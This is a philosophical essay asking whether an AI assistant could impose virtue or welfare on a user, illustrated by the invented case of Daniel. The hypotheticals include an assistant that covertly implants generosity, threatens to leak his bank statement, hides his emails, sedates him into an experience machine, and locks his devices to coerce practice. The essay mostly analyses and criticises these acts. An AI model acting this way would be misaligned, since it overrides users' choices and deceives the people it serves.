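Mele's emphasis on bypassing offers a way to distinguish the two cases. A three-year-old has little control over her mental life for anyone to bypass, and as she gains some, her father's teaching has to work through it. She can ask why Sam gets half, and when she is older she can reject her father's answer. Daniel was an adult with settled opinions, and he had no chance to object before they were gone.

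An awkward consequence of this answer is that if somebody had fitted the implant when Daniel was a newborn, it would have bypassed nothing, and his generosity would be as much his own as Nora's is hers. That may be correct, but it suggests that, on the historical view, the problem is what the implant destroyed and not that it made him generous.

Pugh describes another version of the historical view, on which a desire fails to be a person's own only if a third party controlled how it formed. On this version, Daniel's generosity would be his own if a stroke had caused it, but not if the implant did. Nora's father also set out to shape what she wants, so the desires he gave her would not be her own either, unless his influence fell short of control.

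According to Pugh, the bioethicist David DeGrazia holds that a desire is someone's own if he identifies with it and this hasn't come about mainly through influences that he would find alienating on careful reflection. Nora would probably pass this test. Daniel's result depends on when he reflects, because he would have found the plan appalling on Tuesday evening, but on Wednesday he thinks about Ruth's rent and is thankful. The implant also changed the standards he uses to judge it, so his thanks are poor evidence that it did him no wrong. An upbringing also shapes a child's later opinion of it, but less completely, which is why some adults reject theirs.

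### Controlling conduct and leaving character alone

Unlike the implant, most technologies of this kind in fiction stop people from acting badly without otherwise changing them. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, the state treats a violent young man named Alex with the Ludovico technique, a form of aversion therapy. Whenever he begins to form an intention to hurt someone, he becomes too sick to do it. The prison chaplain complains that the treatment takes away Alex's power to choose. Pugh agrees with a critic who calls this complaint a factual error, because Alex can still decide to attack someone but can't do it. Pugh contrasts this with a revised technique that would change Alex's feelings so that he never decided to attack anyone.

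Alex only conforms. Giving up a fight because he feels ill doesn't make him peaceable, just as being unable to run away doesn't make a soldier brave. Aristotle mentions commanders who beat men for retreating or station them in front of a trench, and says that a person should be brave because it is noble, not because he is forced to be. The revised technique is closer to Daniel's implant, but calming Alex down would not give him good judgement or concern for other people.

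The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a much less noticeable form of control. *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) introduced a computer that watches everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) explains that the machine acts only when someone is about to decide on a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape, or has just decided on one. It then makes him change his mind or forget the idea, and he notices nothing. It leaves petty theft and tax evasion alone, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only when it prevents something worse.

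They don't count the machine as moral enhancement, because it blocks a decision without improving the motives behind it. If it stops a man from committing murder, he remains as willing to kill as he was before.

Most people would never trigger it, and Persson and Savulescu apply an argument from Frankfurt to them. Someone weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced that decision if she had been about to make the wrong one. The mechanism never acts, so she decides exactly as she would have without it, and Persson and Savulescu see no reason to praise her less. The assistant's threat to post a bad review likewise played no part when Daniel told the car buyer about the gearbox only because she had asked.

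From outside, though, nobody could tell whether the machine had intervened. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* includes the complaint that people could no longer justifiably praise themselves or each other for refraining from grave wrongs. This would be a real loss, but it concerns what people could know about each other's characters, and Margaret would still be kind even if her neighbours could not prove it.

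### Harris and the freedom to fall

Harris thinks that these technologies would destroy virtue by removing the possibility of doing wrong. He draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that knowing what is good makes us able to stand, but unless we are also free to fall, good is not a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He does not object to improving people in itself. He recommends teaching children to know right from wrong, to respect others and to imagine themselves in other people's position, along with wide reading and general education.

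Persson and Savulescu answered him with a dilemma in an earlier reply, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine what they do, enhancement leaves them free and only makes those causes lead them more often to do what they think is good. If people are free only because nothing fully determines what they do, their freedom keeps enhancement from being fully effective. This dilemma works against anyone who thinks that every cause of good behaviour takes away freedom. It doesn't answer Mele, who thinks that only some causes do, and who could count the implant among them but not Nora's father.

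DeGrazia replies that a person can act freely even when he is psychologically unable to do otherwise. He says that his values make him incapable of stabbing someone he believes to be innocent and harmless. Squeamishness doesn't explain this, since he could probably stab an attacker to protect a loved one. He thinks that he still refrains freely.

This seems decisive against Harris on the implant. Before the implant, Margaret couldn't have thrown away that letter from the family. If this meant there was no virtue in answering it, people would become less virtuous as their characters became firmer, and Aristotle's third condition would exclude everyone who met it. Harris's slogan is true of Alex, who "must" refrain because his stomach stops him, but not of people who must act well because they see so clearly what is at stake.

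The dispute over the God Machine is harder to settle, because the two sides are partly discussing different things. Harris compares living with an idle mechanism to being in a room that you don't know is locked, and says you aren't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer that if you stay because you want to, you still stay freely. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that people can lose a freedom without trying to use it. If an official secretly cancels your passport, you have lost something even if you never travel. If the machine erased Harris's knowledge of Italian overnight, it would wrong him even if he died before he next needed it. He also cites Locke's much earlier discussion of a locked room, which held that the man inside stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to go.

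Locke's distinction preserves what is plausible in both views. Harris's examples show that the machine would take a liberty from everyone, including people who never wanted to kill. But they don't show that those people deserve less praise for how they live. A woman who has stayed at home to look after her mother is no less devoted to her if her passport is cancelled.

Pugh reads Harris as an Aristotelian and finds a deeper worry in his argument. For Aristotle, a good life consists in using virtue, not just having it. Under the God Machine, a potential victim survives whatever anyone decides, so decisions about grave wrongs no longer affect what happens. Pugh isn't persuaded, because responsibility may require only that it is up to me whether I refrain or the machine stops me. Murder and assault also deprive victims of what they need to live well, so a machine that prevented these crimes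 might protect more virtuous activity than it took away.

The rest of the dispute is about how much the freedom to do terrible things is worth. Harris calls this freedom "certainly as precious, perhaps more precious than life". Persson and Savulescu respond by citing Ivan Karamazov, the Dostoevsky character who describes parents abusing their small daughter and asks why anyone should learn good and evil if it requires such suffering. DeGrazia agrees with them. He would accept the use of a brain chip that made a man change his mind whenever he intended to rape someone, and he doesn't consider the lost freedom a great loss.

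### Impossible, unearned or wrong

These arguments don't show that implanted virtue is impossible. If the implant works as described, Daniel is generous on Wednesday morning. The assistant imposed his character but not his gift to Ruth, which depends entirely on his seeing that she needs it. The constitutive claim is about imposed actions, so it can be true even if someone else caused a person's virtue.

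The claim that Daniel's generosity is not his own achievement still holds, but only to a degree. He contributed nothing to it on Tuesday night and had contributed something by the following March. Pugh discusses an example from the philosopher Tom Douglas, in which a man who feels too little for the global poor sets his television to flash images of poverty too briefly for him to notice. Harris finds this less troubling than a drug because the man chose the method for reasons he understands. Pugh replies that someone could choose a drug in the same way. Likewise, Daniel would have contributed from the beginning if he had asked for the implant for reasons he understood.

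That doesn't show that changing Daniel was wrong. Nora's generosity is largely her father's achievement, and he did nothing wrong in teaching her. Acting on Daniel's brain without giving him reasons isn't enough to make the change wrong either. Under the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle, we should judge an intervention by its harms and benefits, not by whether it works directly on the brain. Pugh points out that an American naval prison once painted its holding cells a shade of pink that supposedly calms people down. The prisoners got no more reasons to be calm from the paint than they would have from a drug.

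Robert Sparrow thinks the wrong lies in the power one party has over another. In *Better living through chemistry*, he argues that the God Machine would make people unfree even if it never intervened, because they would live under its domination. The assistant has more power over Daniel, since it can decide what he cares about. Next month it could use the same implant to make him like its owner's products. If the assistant had only argued with him, he could have refused to change.

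Persson and Savulescu would justify that kind of power where it prevents murder, but they restrict the God Machine so that it would not stop a man from cheating on his taxes. Under that restriction, it would certainly not make Daniel lend a friend her rent. Anyone defending the implant would have to show that making Daniel generous justifies overriding him, and neither Ruth's £200 nor his gratitude on Wednesday is enough to show that.

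## Virtue, pleasure and welfare compared as targets for an AI system

Kant would have said that making Daniel generous was the wrong goal for his assistant. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he names two ends that everyone has a duty to pursue: their own perfection and other people's happiness. He argues that people can't have a duty to pursue their own happiness, because they already want it, and that nobody can have a duty to perfect somebody else.

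A passage in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), at 6:385–386 in the standard numbering, suggests that a system aimed at virtue faces a limit that a system aimed at happiness does not. If so, a designer who found the limit inconvenient could choose another target.

### Kant's asymmetry

In Kant's view, a person's perfection consists in being able to set his own ends by his own idea of duty. I can't do that for him, so Kant thinks it contradictory to say that I must. He also argues that other people can force me to do something that serves their end, but can't force me to make that end my own. For instance, the threat to send out Daniel's bank statement gets him to pay Ruth's rent, but it doesn't make helping her one of his ends.

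Kant defines happiness as satisfaction with one's condition, together with certainty that it will last. Other people can provide much of what this requires. An extra £200 makes Ruth better off, whoever sent it and for whatever reason, but she decides what counts as part of her happiness. Baron and Fahmy stress in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that this rules out paternalism towards sane adults. They quote Kant's remark that he can't benefit such a person by "forcing a gift upon him" that fits only Kant's own idea of happiness.

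An assistant built on this view would aim at something close to welfare, with some limits. It could refuse to help Daniel get things he wrongly thinks will make him happy, unless he had a right to demand them. It also must not tempt him to do anything that might later trouble his conscience. Kant counts this as a duty to promote other people's moral well-being, though only a negative one. So the assistant may decline to find Daniel a better betting site, and it shouldn't offer to write a lie about his gearbox.

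Kant's argument against perfecting others proves less than he claims. Nobody can choose Daniel's ends for him, but somebody else can want him to choose well and make it easier, just as a friend can cook his dinner even though only he can digest it. Baron and Fahmy allow for this, since they take Kant to mean that a person must start and take charge of his own improvement, and that friends can help him reach the ends he has set.

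The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism calls this kind of help indirect promotion. An assistant could promote Daniel's generosity directly only by bringing about his choice, but it could promote it indirectly by telling him when the hardship fund needed volunteers. Kant gives another example when he says that poverty is a great temptation to vice, so a person may have an indirect duty to earn enough to live on. He applies this only to one's own morality, but if money can protect mine, it can presumably protect Ruth's too.

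### A hundred users

The choice of target matters most when one method produces more good conduct and another produces more virtue. In an invented example, a system wants 100 users to give to charity. If it rewards them for giving, 90 give, 10 of them for its own sake. If it teaches them about the people who need help, only 40 give, but 30 of them do so for its own sake.

A system that counts donations will choose rewards over teaching, by 90 donations to 40, and a system that counts the pleasure of being rewarded will also choose rewards. A system that counts people who give for the right reason will choose teaching, by 30 people to 10.

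However, some of the 80 people who gave for the reward may come to care about giving. If a share *c* of them do, rewards produce 10 + 80*c* people with the right motive. This is more than 30 if *c* is above 25 per cent, or more than 20 of the 80 people.

Crowding out raises the threshold for *c*. If the rewards first destroy the good motive of the original 10 givers, all 90 givers start without it, so 90*c* must exceed 30 and *c* must be above one third. If only half of the original 10 lose their motive, the threshold is about 29 per cent. The increase is limited because most of the people the rewards reach had no good motive to lose.

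The comparison is slightly unfair to teaching, since 10 of the people who gave after being taught also lacked the right motive. If the same share *c* of them acquire it later, teaching produces 30 + 10*c* people who give from the right motive. Rewards then produce more such people only if *c* is above about 29 per cent, or above 37.5 per cent if the rewards first crowd out the original motive.

Nobody knows the rate *c*, and the gym experiments don't help much because they counted visits, not motives. A designer who wants users to become generous therefore can't rule out rewards on the basis of Aristotle alone. The 80 paid-for gifts weren't generous, but whether paying for them was a bad way to make people generous depends on *c*.

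A system that only counts donations would still have a reason to care about motives if it looked several years ahead. Suppose it can afford rewards for only one year, and everyone without the right motive stops giving when the rewards end. Rewards produce 90 donations in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while teaching produces 40 in the first year and 30 a year afterwards. Three years after the rewards end, teaching has produced 130 donations in total and rewards have produced 120. The system would lose this reason to care about motives if it could pay for rewards forever.

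### Pleasure and the experience machine

A system that aimed at pleasure could ignore Daniel's motives altogether. Robert Nozick described the extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his experience machine, a person floats in a tank while electrodes attached to his brain give him whatever experiences he likes. He thinks he is writing a great novel or making a friend, and has no idea that he is in a tank. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in because we want to actually do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experience.

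People may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine partly because they prefer the life they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along. When he told them only that their real life was quite different, nearly half said they would stay. This makes Nozick's case weaker evidence against hedonism than many philosophers have assumed.

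Whatever most people would choose, though, the experience machine still tests whether a target would restrain an AI system. Suppose Daniel refuses to get into the tank, and the assistant puts him there in his sleep. He wakes up delighted and doesn't remember objecting. By the hedonic standard, every pleasant hour he spends there counts. Overriding his refusal would matter only if it made him unhappy, and it didn't, because he was asleep. If we are horrified by this, we have a reason to reject pleasure as the target, but a system that had already accepted it would have no reason to stop.

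Some pleasures depend on a person's belief that they made a choice. Daniel enjoys having helped Ruth partly because he thinks it was his own decision. That belief can support his enjoyment even if it is false, so a system that aims to give him pleasure has a reason to hide its influence. A system that aimed to make him generous would gain nothing by convincing him that he had chosen to give when he hadn't.

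Nozick also imagined a transformation machine, which would turn us into whatever kind of person we wanted to be. He thought nobody would use it and then get straight into the tank, so we must want more than good experiences and a good character. Daniel's implant is a transformation machine that he didn't ask for. If the assistant fitted the implant and then put him in the tank, he might send £200 to an imaginary Ruth, for her sake and with perfect judgement, but the real Ruth would still be short on her rent.

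### Desires that the system produced

A system that aims to satisfy desires has to pay attention to what its users want, but it can also change what they want. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines someone offering to make you addicted to a drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire will be neither pleasant nor painful unless you have to wait too long, and he will give you all the doses you need. You will therefore have one more strong desire satisfied every day. If well-being were simply the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction would make you better off.

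Daniel's assistant could do something similar by inventing a daily "generosity score", getting him into the habit of wanting to see it at eight o'clock, and showing it to him then. After a year, the assistant would have satisfied 365 desires that he wouldn't have had without it.

Parfit's example led him to consider theories that count only global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You might want each dose of a drug and still not want to live as an addict. Some life satisfaction theories of well-being give a similar answer. Plant (2025) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that life satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from the global desire theory. He adds that they are the only accounts of well-being on which individuals decide for themselves what makes their lives go well.

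This protects Daniel from the score, but not from an assistant that can change what he wants from life. Before the implant he wanted to be rich and left alone, and afterwards he wanted to be someone his friends could rely on. A system that took an easier route could persuade him to want very little, then report that he had everything he wanted.

The designer might respond by counting only the desires Daniel had before he started using the assistant. That would remove the incentive to produce new ones, but it would also ignore the ways he changes. If the assistant recommended a French film and he discovered at 45 that he loved French cinema, his new interest would not count. It would be better to count the desires he would keep if he knew how he had acquired them. Daniel would probably keep his desire for the films and drop his desire for the score. But the desire for the score is just as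 much a desire, so the restraint on the system comes from this added condition and not from the aim of satisfying desires.

### Sumner's two requirements

The philosopher L. W. Sumner included conditions of this kind in his theory of welfare. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he holds that a person's life goes well for her when she is satisfied with it and her satisfaction is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous.

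Sumner's example of uninformed satisfaction is a woman who has been happy for years with a partner she wrongly believes to be faithful. When she finds out, she may decide that those years were a waste, or that she was happy all the same. Sumner thinks the judgement is hers, so a false belief matters only if the truth would have changed how she felt about her life. By this test, the filtered inbox may or may not have harmed Daniel, because he might be furious or grateful if he learned that the assistant had hidden his brother's emails for a year.

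Sumner requires autonomy because people can learn to be satisfied with too little. Someone who has lived in poverty or under another person's control may say she is content because she has stopped expecting anything better. Her satisfaction counts toward her welfare only if she judges her life by standards really her own.

It is harder to say when a standard is someone's own. *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (Wilkinson, 2003) points out that Sumner accepts that people can genuinely endorse something even after indoctrination. On that view, a bad history doesn't necessarily make a person's satisfaction inauthentic. If the altered Daniel can still think critically about his life, and is satisfied with it when he knows about the implant, Sumner may have to count him as better off. The requirements therefore rule out keeping Daniel ignorant of anything that would change his mind and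 damaging his ability to think it over, but they don't clearly rule out changing him in a way he would approve of afterwards.

Suppose the old, stingy Daniel knows what he is missing, has thought about it, and is perfectly satisfied. A system that aimed at informed life satisfaction would have no reason to make him generous for his own sake, but a system that aimed at virtue would.

### Dworkin's endorsement constraint

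According to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint, nothing makes a person's life better unless that person endorses it. For example, a man whom everybody loves gains little from being loved if he thinks love is worthless. If Dworkin was right, the limit on imposing virtue applies to everything an assistant might do for Daniel's own good.

*Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) quotes a similar claim by the political philosopher Will Kymlicka that "no life goes better by being led from the outside". Kymlicka concluded that a government defeats its own purpose if it tries to improve people's lives by overriding their beliefs about value. Fletcher made the same objection to punishing people into morality, but Kymlicka applies it to every part of a good life.

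Dworkin thought of a good life as a skilful response to a challenge that includes working out what is worth doing. He hoped to give liberals a better reason for tolerance than the wish to avoid conflict. As *How Liberal is Liberal Equality* explains, he wanted to make liberal politics "continuous" with personal ethics instead of a compromise in which people put their convictions aside. Sládeček notes that even if everyone accepted the same list of goods, Dworkin would deny that life goes better when other people have "narrowed, simplified and bowdlerized" it in advance.

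The constraint allows some interference. Dworkin distinguished volitional paternalism, which helps people get what they already want, from critical paternalism, which overrides their convictions about what is good for them. If an assistant blocks Daniel's payment to a fraudster, that is volitional paternalism, because he wants to keep his money. Blocking his subscription to a sports channel on the grounds that sport is a waste of his life would be critical paternalism.

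Endorsement is also a weaker requirement than virtue, because Daniel can give it later. In June, he may be glad of January's preset donation. On Dworkin's view, that might make the donation a good part of his life, but it still wouldn't have been a generous act. Even if all welfare requires endorsement, a system that aims at virtuous actions faces a stricter limit than one that aims at welfare.

Dworkin insisted that later endorsement be genuine. He excluded cases in which someone is hypnotised, brainwashed or frightened into it, because he thought endorsement had to be the person's own achievement. So he would probably have discounted the altered Daniel's gratitude on Wednesday.

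*Liberalism and Paternalism* objects that these limits are arbitrary once Dworkin has accepted that people can come to endorse what others did to them. It also objects that he focuses too much on profound convictions, when many of people's views are fairly unreflective and the law inevitably helps to shape them. This second objection applies even more to an assistant that Daniel talks to every day. He may never have wondered whether watching sport is a waste of time, and whatever the assistant says about it will affect what he thinks. But the limit on fear doesn't seem arbitrary, because if Daniel says he values French lessons out of fear of what the assistant will do otherwise, he hasn't yet judged whether they are worthwhile.

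### Wilkinson, Arneson and Hurka against the constraint

One of Wilkinson's three reasons for rejecting Dworkin's constraint is that, for some important mistakes people make about their lives, it is either implausible or too narrow to rule out all the paternalism Dworkin opposed. Suppose Daniel thinks blood pressure tablets are worthless because he wrongly believes they don't work. If the tablets saved him from a stroke, it is hard to accept that they did him no good until he changed his mind. Dworkin could make an exception for mistakes about facts, but then the constraint would no longer protect people from officials who thought they knew the facts better.

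Another objection is that people change their minds. Daniel might be proud of his savings at 30, think he wasted his youth on them at 50, and be proud again at 70. Wilkinson thinks no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible results in such cases. The latest opinion isn't always the best, and Wilkinson cites Parfit's example of poets who become worse judges of their own poems as they age.

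Wilkinson also denies that Dworkin's main argument, from integrity, supports the constraint. Dworkin wanted people's lives to express their own convictions. But we normally say that people lose their integrity by betraying what they believe, not by what others do to them. Daniel hasn't betrayed anything if the assistant blocks his account. People also sometimes choose against their convictions, like the Jehovah's Witness Dworkin discusses, who believes blood transfusions are wrong but asks for one when he needs it. Dworkin thinks the man has a right to the transfusion, although refusing it would better serve his integrity. This is a good objection because it shows that protecting someone's integrity and respecting his choices can require opposite things.

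Arneson's *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, which Wilkinson lists among his criticisms of Dworkin, separates the life that is best for a person from the one that is morally best. According to Sládeček, Arneson argues that coercion can satisfy Dworkin's endorsement constraint by producing the endorsement it requires. Pressure might lead someone to a way of life she values when she would otherwise have drifted from one goal to another without really caring about any of them. Arneson also points out that people can think an activity is valuable without making it their aim. For example, Daniel agrees that it would be good to speak French properly, but he has never opened his textbook. If that weak endorsement is enough, the constraint doesn't stop the assistant from locking his television until he has studied his verbs.

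Thomas Hurka, a perfectionist, distinguishes two versions of the claim. On the strong version, an activity has no value for someone who doesn't endorse it. Hurka thinks this is absurd, because Kafka's dissatisfaction with his own work didn't make it worthless. On the weak version, endorsement adds a lot to an activity's value, but the activity can have some value without it. This is much more plausible, but it allows a very good activity that someone doesn't endorse to be worth more than a trivial one that he does. Kafka's books are a slightly awkward example, because a book's value to its readers isn't the same as its value to the author's life, a problem that the example of Daniel's blood pressure tablets avoids.

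Hurka adds that coercion needn't dictate what people do. If there are ten activities and the worst is bad in itself, banning it leaves nine to choose from. People might then spend their time on something worthless, but that is still better than doing something bad. Somebody has to decide which activity is worst, though. Hurka's own example is people who want to ban homosexuality because they think it is evil. Sládeček replies that the opinion of one group, often held for religious reasons, can't justify a law. An AI system that ranked activities for its users could make the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale.

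### Sládeček's defence

Sládeček defends the constraint by arguing that it matters who applies the pressure. Hurka imagines a philosopher whose wife makes him read philosophy when he would rather watch television. The philosopher is weak-willed but knows that reading is better, and he may be grateful. Sládeček accepts that a husband might put up with this from his wife, but says he would feel differently if the police came and switched off the television, because people give those close to them permission to interfere that they don't give the state.

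It isn't obvious which of these an AI assistant resembles. It knows Daniel's habits as a wife might, but it belongs to a company that may have millions of other users, and he can't find out its motives by living with it. On Sládeček's view, the best way to settle this would be to look at the licence Daniel gave. If he asked the assistant to nag him about his French, it may do that, but it may not lock the television, because he didn't ask it to.

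Sládeček argues against Arneson that someone who has settled into a more focused life needn't think badly of her earlier one. A woman might have enjoyed drifting when she was single and then enjoyed a career and a family, without regarding the earlier years as worthless. Someone who admires hard work doesn't thereby agree to let other people force him to work. And banning even a trivial pleasure deprives the person who enjoyed it of something valuable, unless enjoyment has no value at all.

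Sládeček doesn't conclude that governments must treat all activities alike. A person can think it right to subsidise opera or preserve old buildings without intending to visit either. A council can build running paths before anyone in the town wants to run. Similarly, an assistant could recommend concerts to Daniel more often than betting sites, and he would have little to complain about if he could ignore the recommendations.

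Most of this defence shows that coercion would be illegitimate. But Hurka and Arneson were asking whether coercion could improve the coerced person's life, and it might do so even if it were illegitimate. So the strong version of the constraint still looks false. The weak version still holds, and it gives any welfarist system a good reason to prefer help that its users value, but it doesn't make imposed welfare impossible. Daniel benefits from the tablets if they prevent a stroke, whereas a gift he was paid to make isn't generous, however much benefit it brings.

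### Perfectionist goods that depend less on choice

Virtue is only one of the things perfectionists value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism also mentions friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience, and says that many perfectionist goods require self-direction. How much they require varies a good deal.

Friendship depends on choice at least as much as virtue does. The assistant could book lunch for Daniel and Ruth every Friday and pay them to turn up. They might become friends over the months, but if either came only for the money, they wouldn't be friends yet. To bring about a friendship, the assistant would have to persuade two people, whereas generosity requires persuading only one.

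Health, at the other extreme, depends little on a person's motives. A vaccine works on someone who is asleep, or who had it only because his employer insisted. Staying healthy usually takes years of decisions about food and exercise, but if Daniel runs three times a week only because he is paid £100 a month, his heart benefits as much as it would if he loved running.

Knowledge and skill fall in between. Daniel has to pay attention to learn French verbs, and no one can do that for him. But if he learned them because the assistant had threatened him, he would still know them. Many good pianists practised as children because their parents made them. A system that aimed at knowledge would fail if it taught Daniel something false, so it would have some reason to be honest with him, but much less reason to avoid bribes and threats.

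Kant's idea of perfection includes both natural abilities and the will, and he thinks people have a duty to develop both in themselves. But his reason for denying a duty to perfect others applies mainly to the will. Nobody else can set Daniel's ends for him, but a teacher can do a great deal to improve his French. Kant's asymmetry would therefore be more convincing if it covered only moral perfection and left open a duty to help other people develop their talents.

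Suppose an AI system aims at flourishing in general and gets equal credit for improving its users' health and their friendships. It can improve their health with payments and reminders, but a friendship depends on what two people come to feel about each other. The system might end up with many users who are healthy but have no friends.

### Ranking the targets

The more an AI system would fail by its own standard if it imposed a target on people, the more that target limits how the system can pursue it. The table starts with the target that limits the system most. It shows what would happen if the assistant paid or threatened Daniel to get him to act, and if it changed him overnight with an implant.

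| Target | Paying or threatening Daniel | Changing him overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous action, friendship | Fails if that is why he acts | Can succeed, if he later acts for the right reasons |
| Welfare that he must endorse (Dworkin) | Fails unless he genuinely comes to endorse the result | Probably fails |
| Informed and autonomous life satisfaction (Sumner) | Can succeed if he is satisfied when he knows the facts | Unclear |
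| Virtuous character | Succeeds if virtue follows | Succeeds |
| Knowledge and skill | Often succeeds | Succeeds |
| Satisfied desires, whatever produced them | Succeeds if it satisfies more than it frustrates | Succeeds |
| Pleasure, health | Succeeds if he feels better or is healthier overall | Succeeds |

Virtuous action comes first because nothing that happens later can make a gift virtuous if it was made for £250. But the order of the first two targets depends on the method. Dworkin's constraint would rule out the implant, whereas a system that aimed only to make Daniel act generously in future might use it. The strong form of that constraint is probably false, so ordinary welfare belongs lower than the second row suggests.

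Virtue also appears twice in the comparison, in widely separated places. A system can't make a particular gift generous by paying for it, but if it wants Daniel to be a generous man in five years' time, it can pay for as many gifts as it likes, provided that enough of the people it pays come to care. In the invented example, that meant between a quarter and three eighths of them.

The ranking covers only methods. A system that aims at virtue may be careful about how it influences Daniel and still have a reason to keep trying for the rest of his life, because it would consider his contentment a poor substitute for generosity. A system that aimed at informed life satisfaction would be more likely to leave him alone.

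The ranking also assumes that the system can tell whether it has succeeded. Kant doubted that people could be certain their own motives were pure in even a single action. An assistant that can't see why people give may have to count how many do. If it counts while the rewards are running, it will rank 90 donations above 40, whatever its designer intended. It would do better to count again after the rewards had stopped, when only the 10 and the 30 in the invented example would still be giving.

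## What a system aiming at virtue could still impose

An AI system designed to make Daniel generous would fail if it paid him for each gift. But that doesn't give him a right to be left alone, because such a right would protect him even from interference that worked. The argument about virtue shows only that some methods can't produce a virtuous action. The system could avoid those methods and still control much of Daniel's life by taking away options that make him worse, forcing him to practise, or restricting him for the sake of other people's characters.

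### Taking away bad options

Suppose Daniel has started betting on football. He loses about £40 most Saturdays, which he can afford, but he checks the odds during dinner and has begun lying to his brother about the betting. The assistant blocks every betting site on his phone.

The block doesn't make Daniel temperate, and its designer needn't think it does. The legal philosopher Robert George similarly accepts the constitutive claim but still thinks a government may ban vices. *Making Men Moral*, a First Things review of his book of the same name, quotes his remark that "Laws cannot make men moral." George thinks people become moral only by freely doing the right thing for the right reason, and that a law can command no more than outward conformity.

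George's case begins with temptation. People often know what they should do but do something more pleasant, and a penalty makes the pleasant option less attractive. A ban can also stop people from getting used to a vice, and some may come to see that they are better off without it. Parents can't achieve this on their own if drugs and pornography are available everywhere. George compares the problem to pollution. Governments restrict private activity to protect the natural environment, and he thinks they may protect a society's "moral ecology" too.

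George also says that a government may not ban anything valuable or morally indifferent, and that it needn't ban every vice. Lawmakers might tolerate a vice because officials could abuse the power to ban it, or because compulsory good behaviour encourages hypocrisy. Daniel could use any of these points against the block. He might say that football is more fun with £5 on the result, or that an assistant able to block betting sites could also block its owner's competitors. But he couldn't complain that the block gives him an ulterior motive.

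George makes an exception for religion, which he thinks no government may coerce, because faith and worship have to be free. First Things points out that he has also said morality has to be free. If a ban can help people become moral by keeping them away from corrupting habits, force might also help them become religious. Augustine argued this in a letter to Vincentius, a bishop of the breakaway Donatist church. Augustine had once opposed religious coercion, but changed his mind partly because people who returned to the Church under pressure later supported it willingly.

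The comparison also poses a problem for a designer, because an assistant that may block betting sites to protect Daniel's character could, on the same grounds, block a podcast that encourages him to look after himself first. Something other than the nature of virtue has to rule this out. The review suggests basing religious freedom on freedom of speech and assembly, which would also protect the podcast.

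### Making Daniel practise

Aristotle and Aquinas expected law to make people practise good conduct as well as avoid bad conduct. Suppose the assistant freezes Daniel's bank card, except for groceries, until he has worked three hours at the hardship fund. He goes because he wants his card back. The designer can admit that this first shift isn't generous, because she hopes he will volunteer for one in two years' time.

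She may be wrong about what will happen. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, defends a state that promotes good lives but thinks most direct coercion is counterproductive and less effective than gentler measures. He offers this as a judgement, not a finding, and it may not hold for every kind of practice.

She would also have trouble knowing when to stop, because if Daniel works badly he seems to need more practice, and if he works well the practice seems to be succeeding. As with the reminders to give, she could find out whether he still needs it only by stopping for a while.

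But if the method worked on 95 people out of 100, and they were glad of it afterwards, the argument about virtue would give no reason not to use it. Daniel could still object that his Saturdays were his own, and many people would agree with him.

### Restricting Daniel to improve other people

Now suppose Daniel's betting is harmless. He puts £5 on the Grand National every April and otherwise never thinks about betting. Colin, another user of the same assistant, has usually gambled away most of his wages by the tenth of the month. The company blocks betting for everyone, which helps Colin but leaves Daniel worse off.

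Steven Wall defends restrictions of this kind in his 2023 book, *Enforcing Morality*. In a review of the same name, Arneson (2025) explains that Wall supports "ethical environmentalism", a collective effort to improve the morally significant features of a society that affect nearly everyone in it. Wall counts rewards as well as penalties as enforcement. He also accepts measures that benefit some people and disadvantage others. These measures may even leave some people with less than a fully just society would give them, provided that the measures make things more just overall and help bring about such a society.

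To show how this could be fair, Arneson divides people into those who choose prudently and everyone else. Prudent people gain nothing from a ban on heroin, because without the ban they would use heroin only when it improved their lives. Others may gain a great deal. Prudent people also tend to have better lives, so fairness may favour the ban if it means giving some priority to people who are badly off. By the same reasoning, Daniel should give up his £5 bet to protect Colin's wages.

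Some very imprudent people would get around the ban and end up much worse off, and Wall accepts that this has to count in the calculation. People who choose badly may also bear some responsibility for the results, which weakens their claim on others, but Wall replies that they still have one. He adds that Colin is responsible for his bets but not for the circumstances in which he makes them, which in a democracy are the responsibility of all citizens.

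So far the benefit to Colin is money, but the same reasoning can apply to character. Suppose the assistant publishes its users' donations, hoping that people who see others give will start to care about giving. Daniel, who used to help Ruth privately, now has an audience for every gift. If ten other users become generous and he becomes vain, a system that adds up virtue across its users will count this as progress.

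The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a perfectionism that only maximised human excellence could in principle justify sacrificing people with little potential for the sake of people with a lot. If Aristotle was right that stinginess is incurable, Daniel would likely be among the people sacrificed. Perfectionists can avoid this by adding independent principles about how to treat people, but then those principles protect Daniel, rather than the value of virtue.

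### Raz and Quong on subsidies

A designer might give up force and only make good options cheaper. Joseph Raz defends roughly this policy for governments. *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* (Billingham, 2017) explains that Raz thinks respect for people's autonomy allows coercion only to prevent harm. He also thinks autonomous people need an adequate range of worthwhile options, so a government may provide or subsidise them. Similarly, the company could add £2 a month to Daniel's fee and spend it on free concerts and evening classes, which he could ignore.

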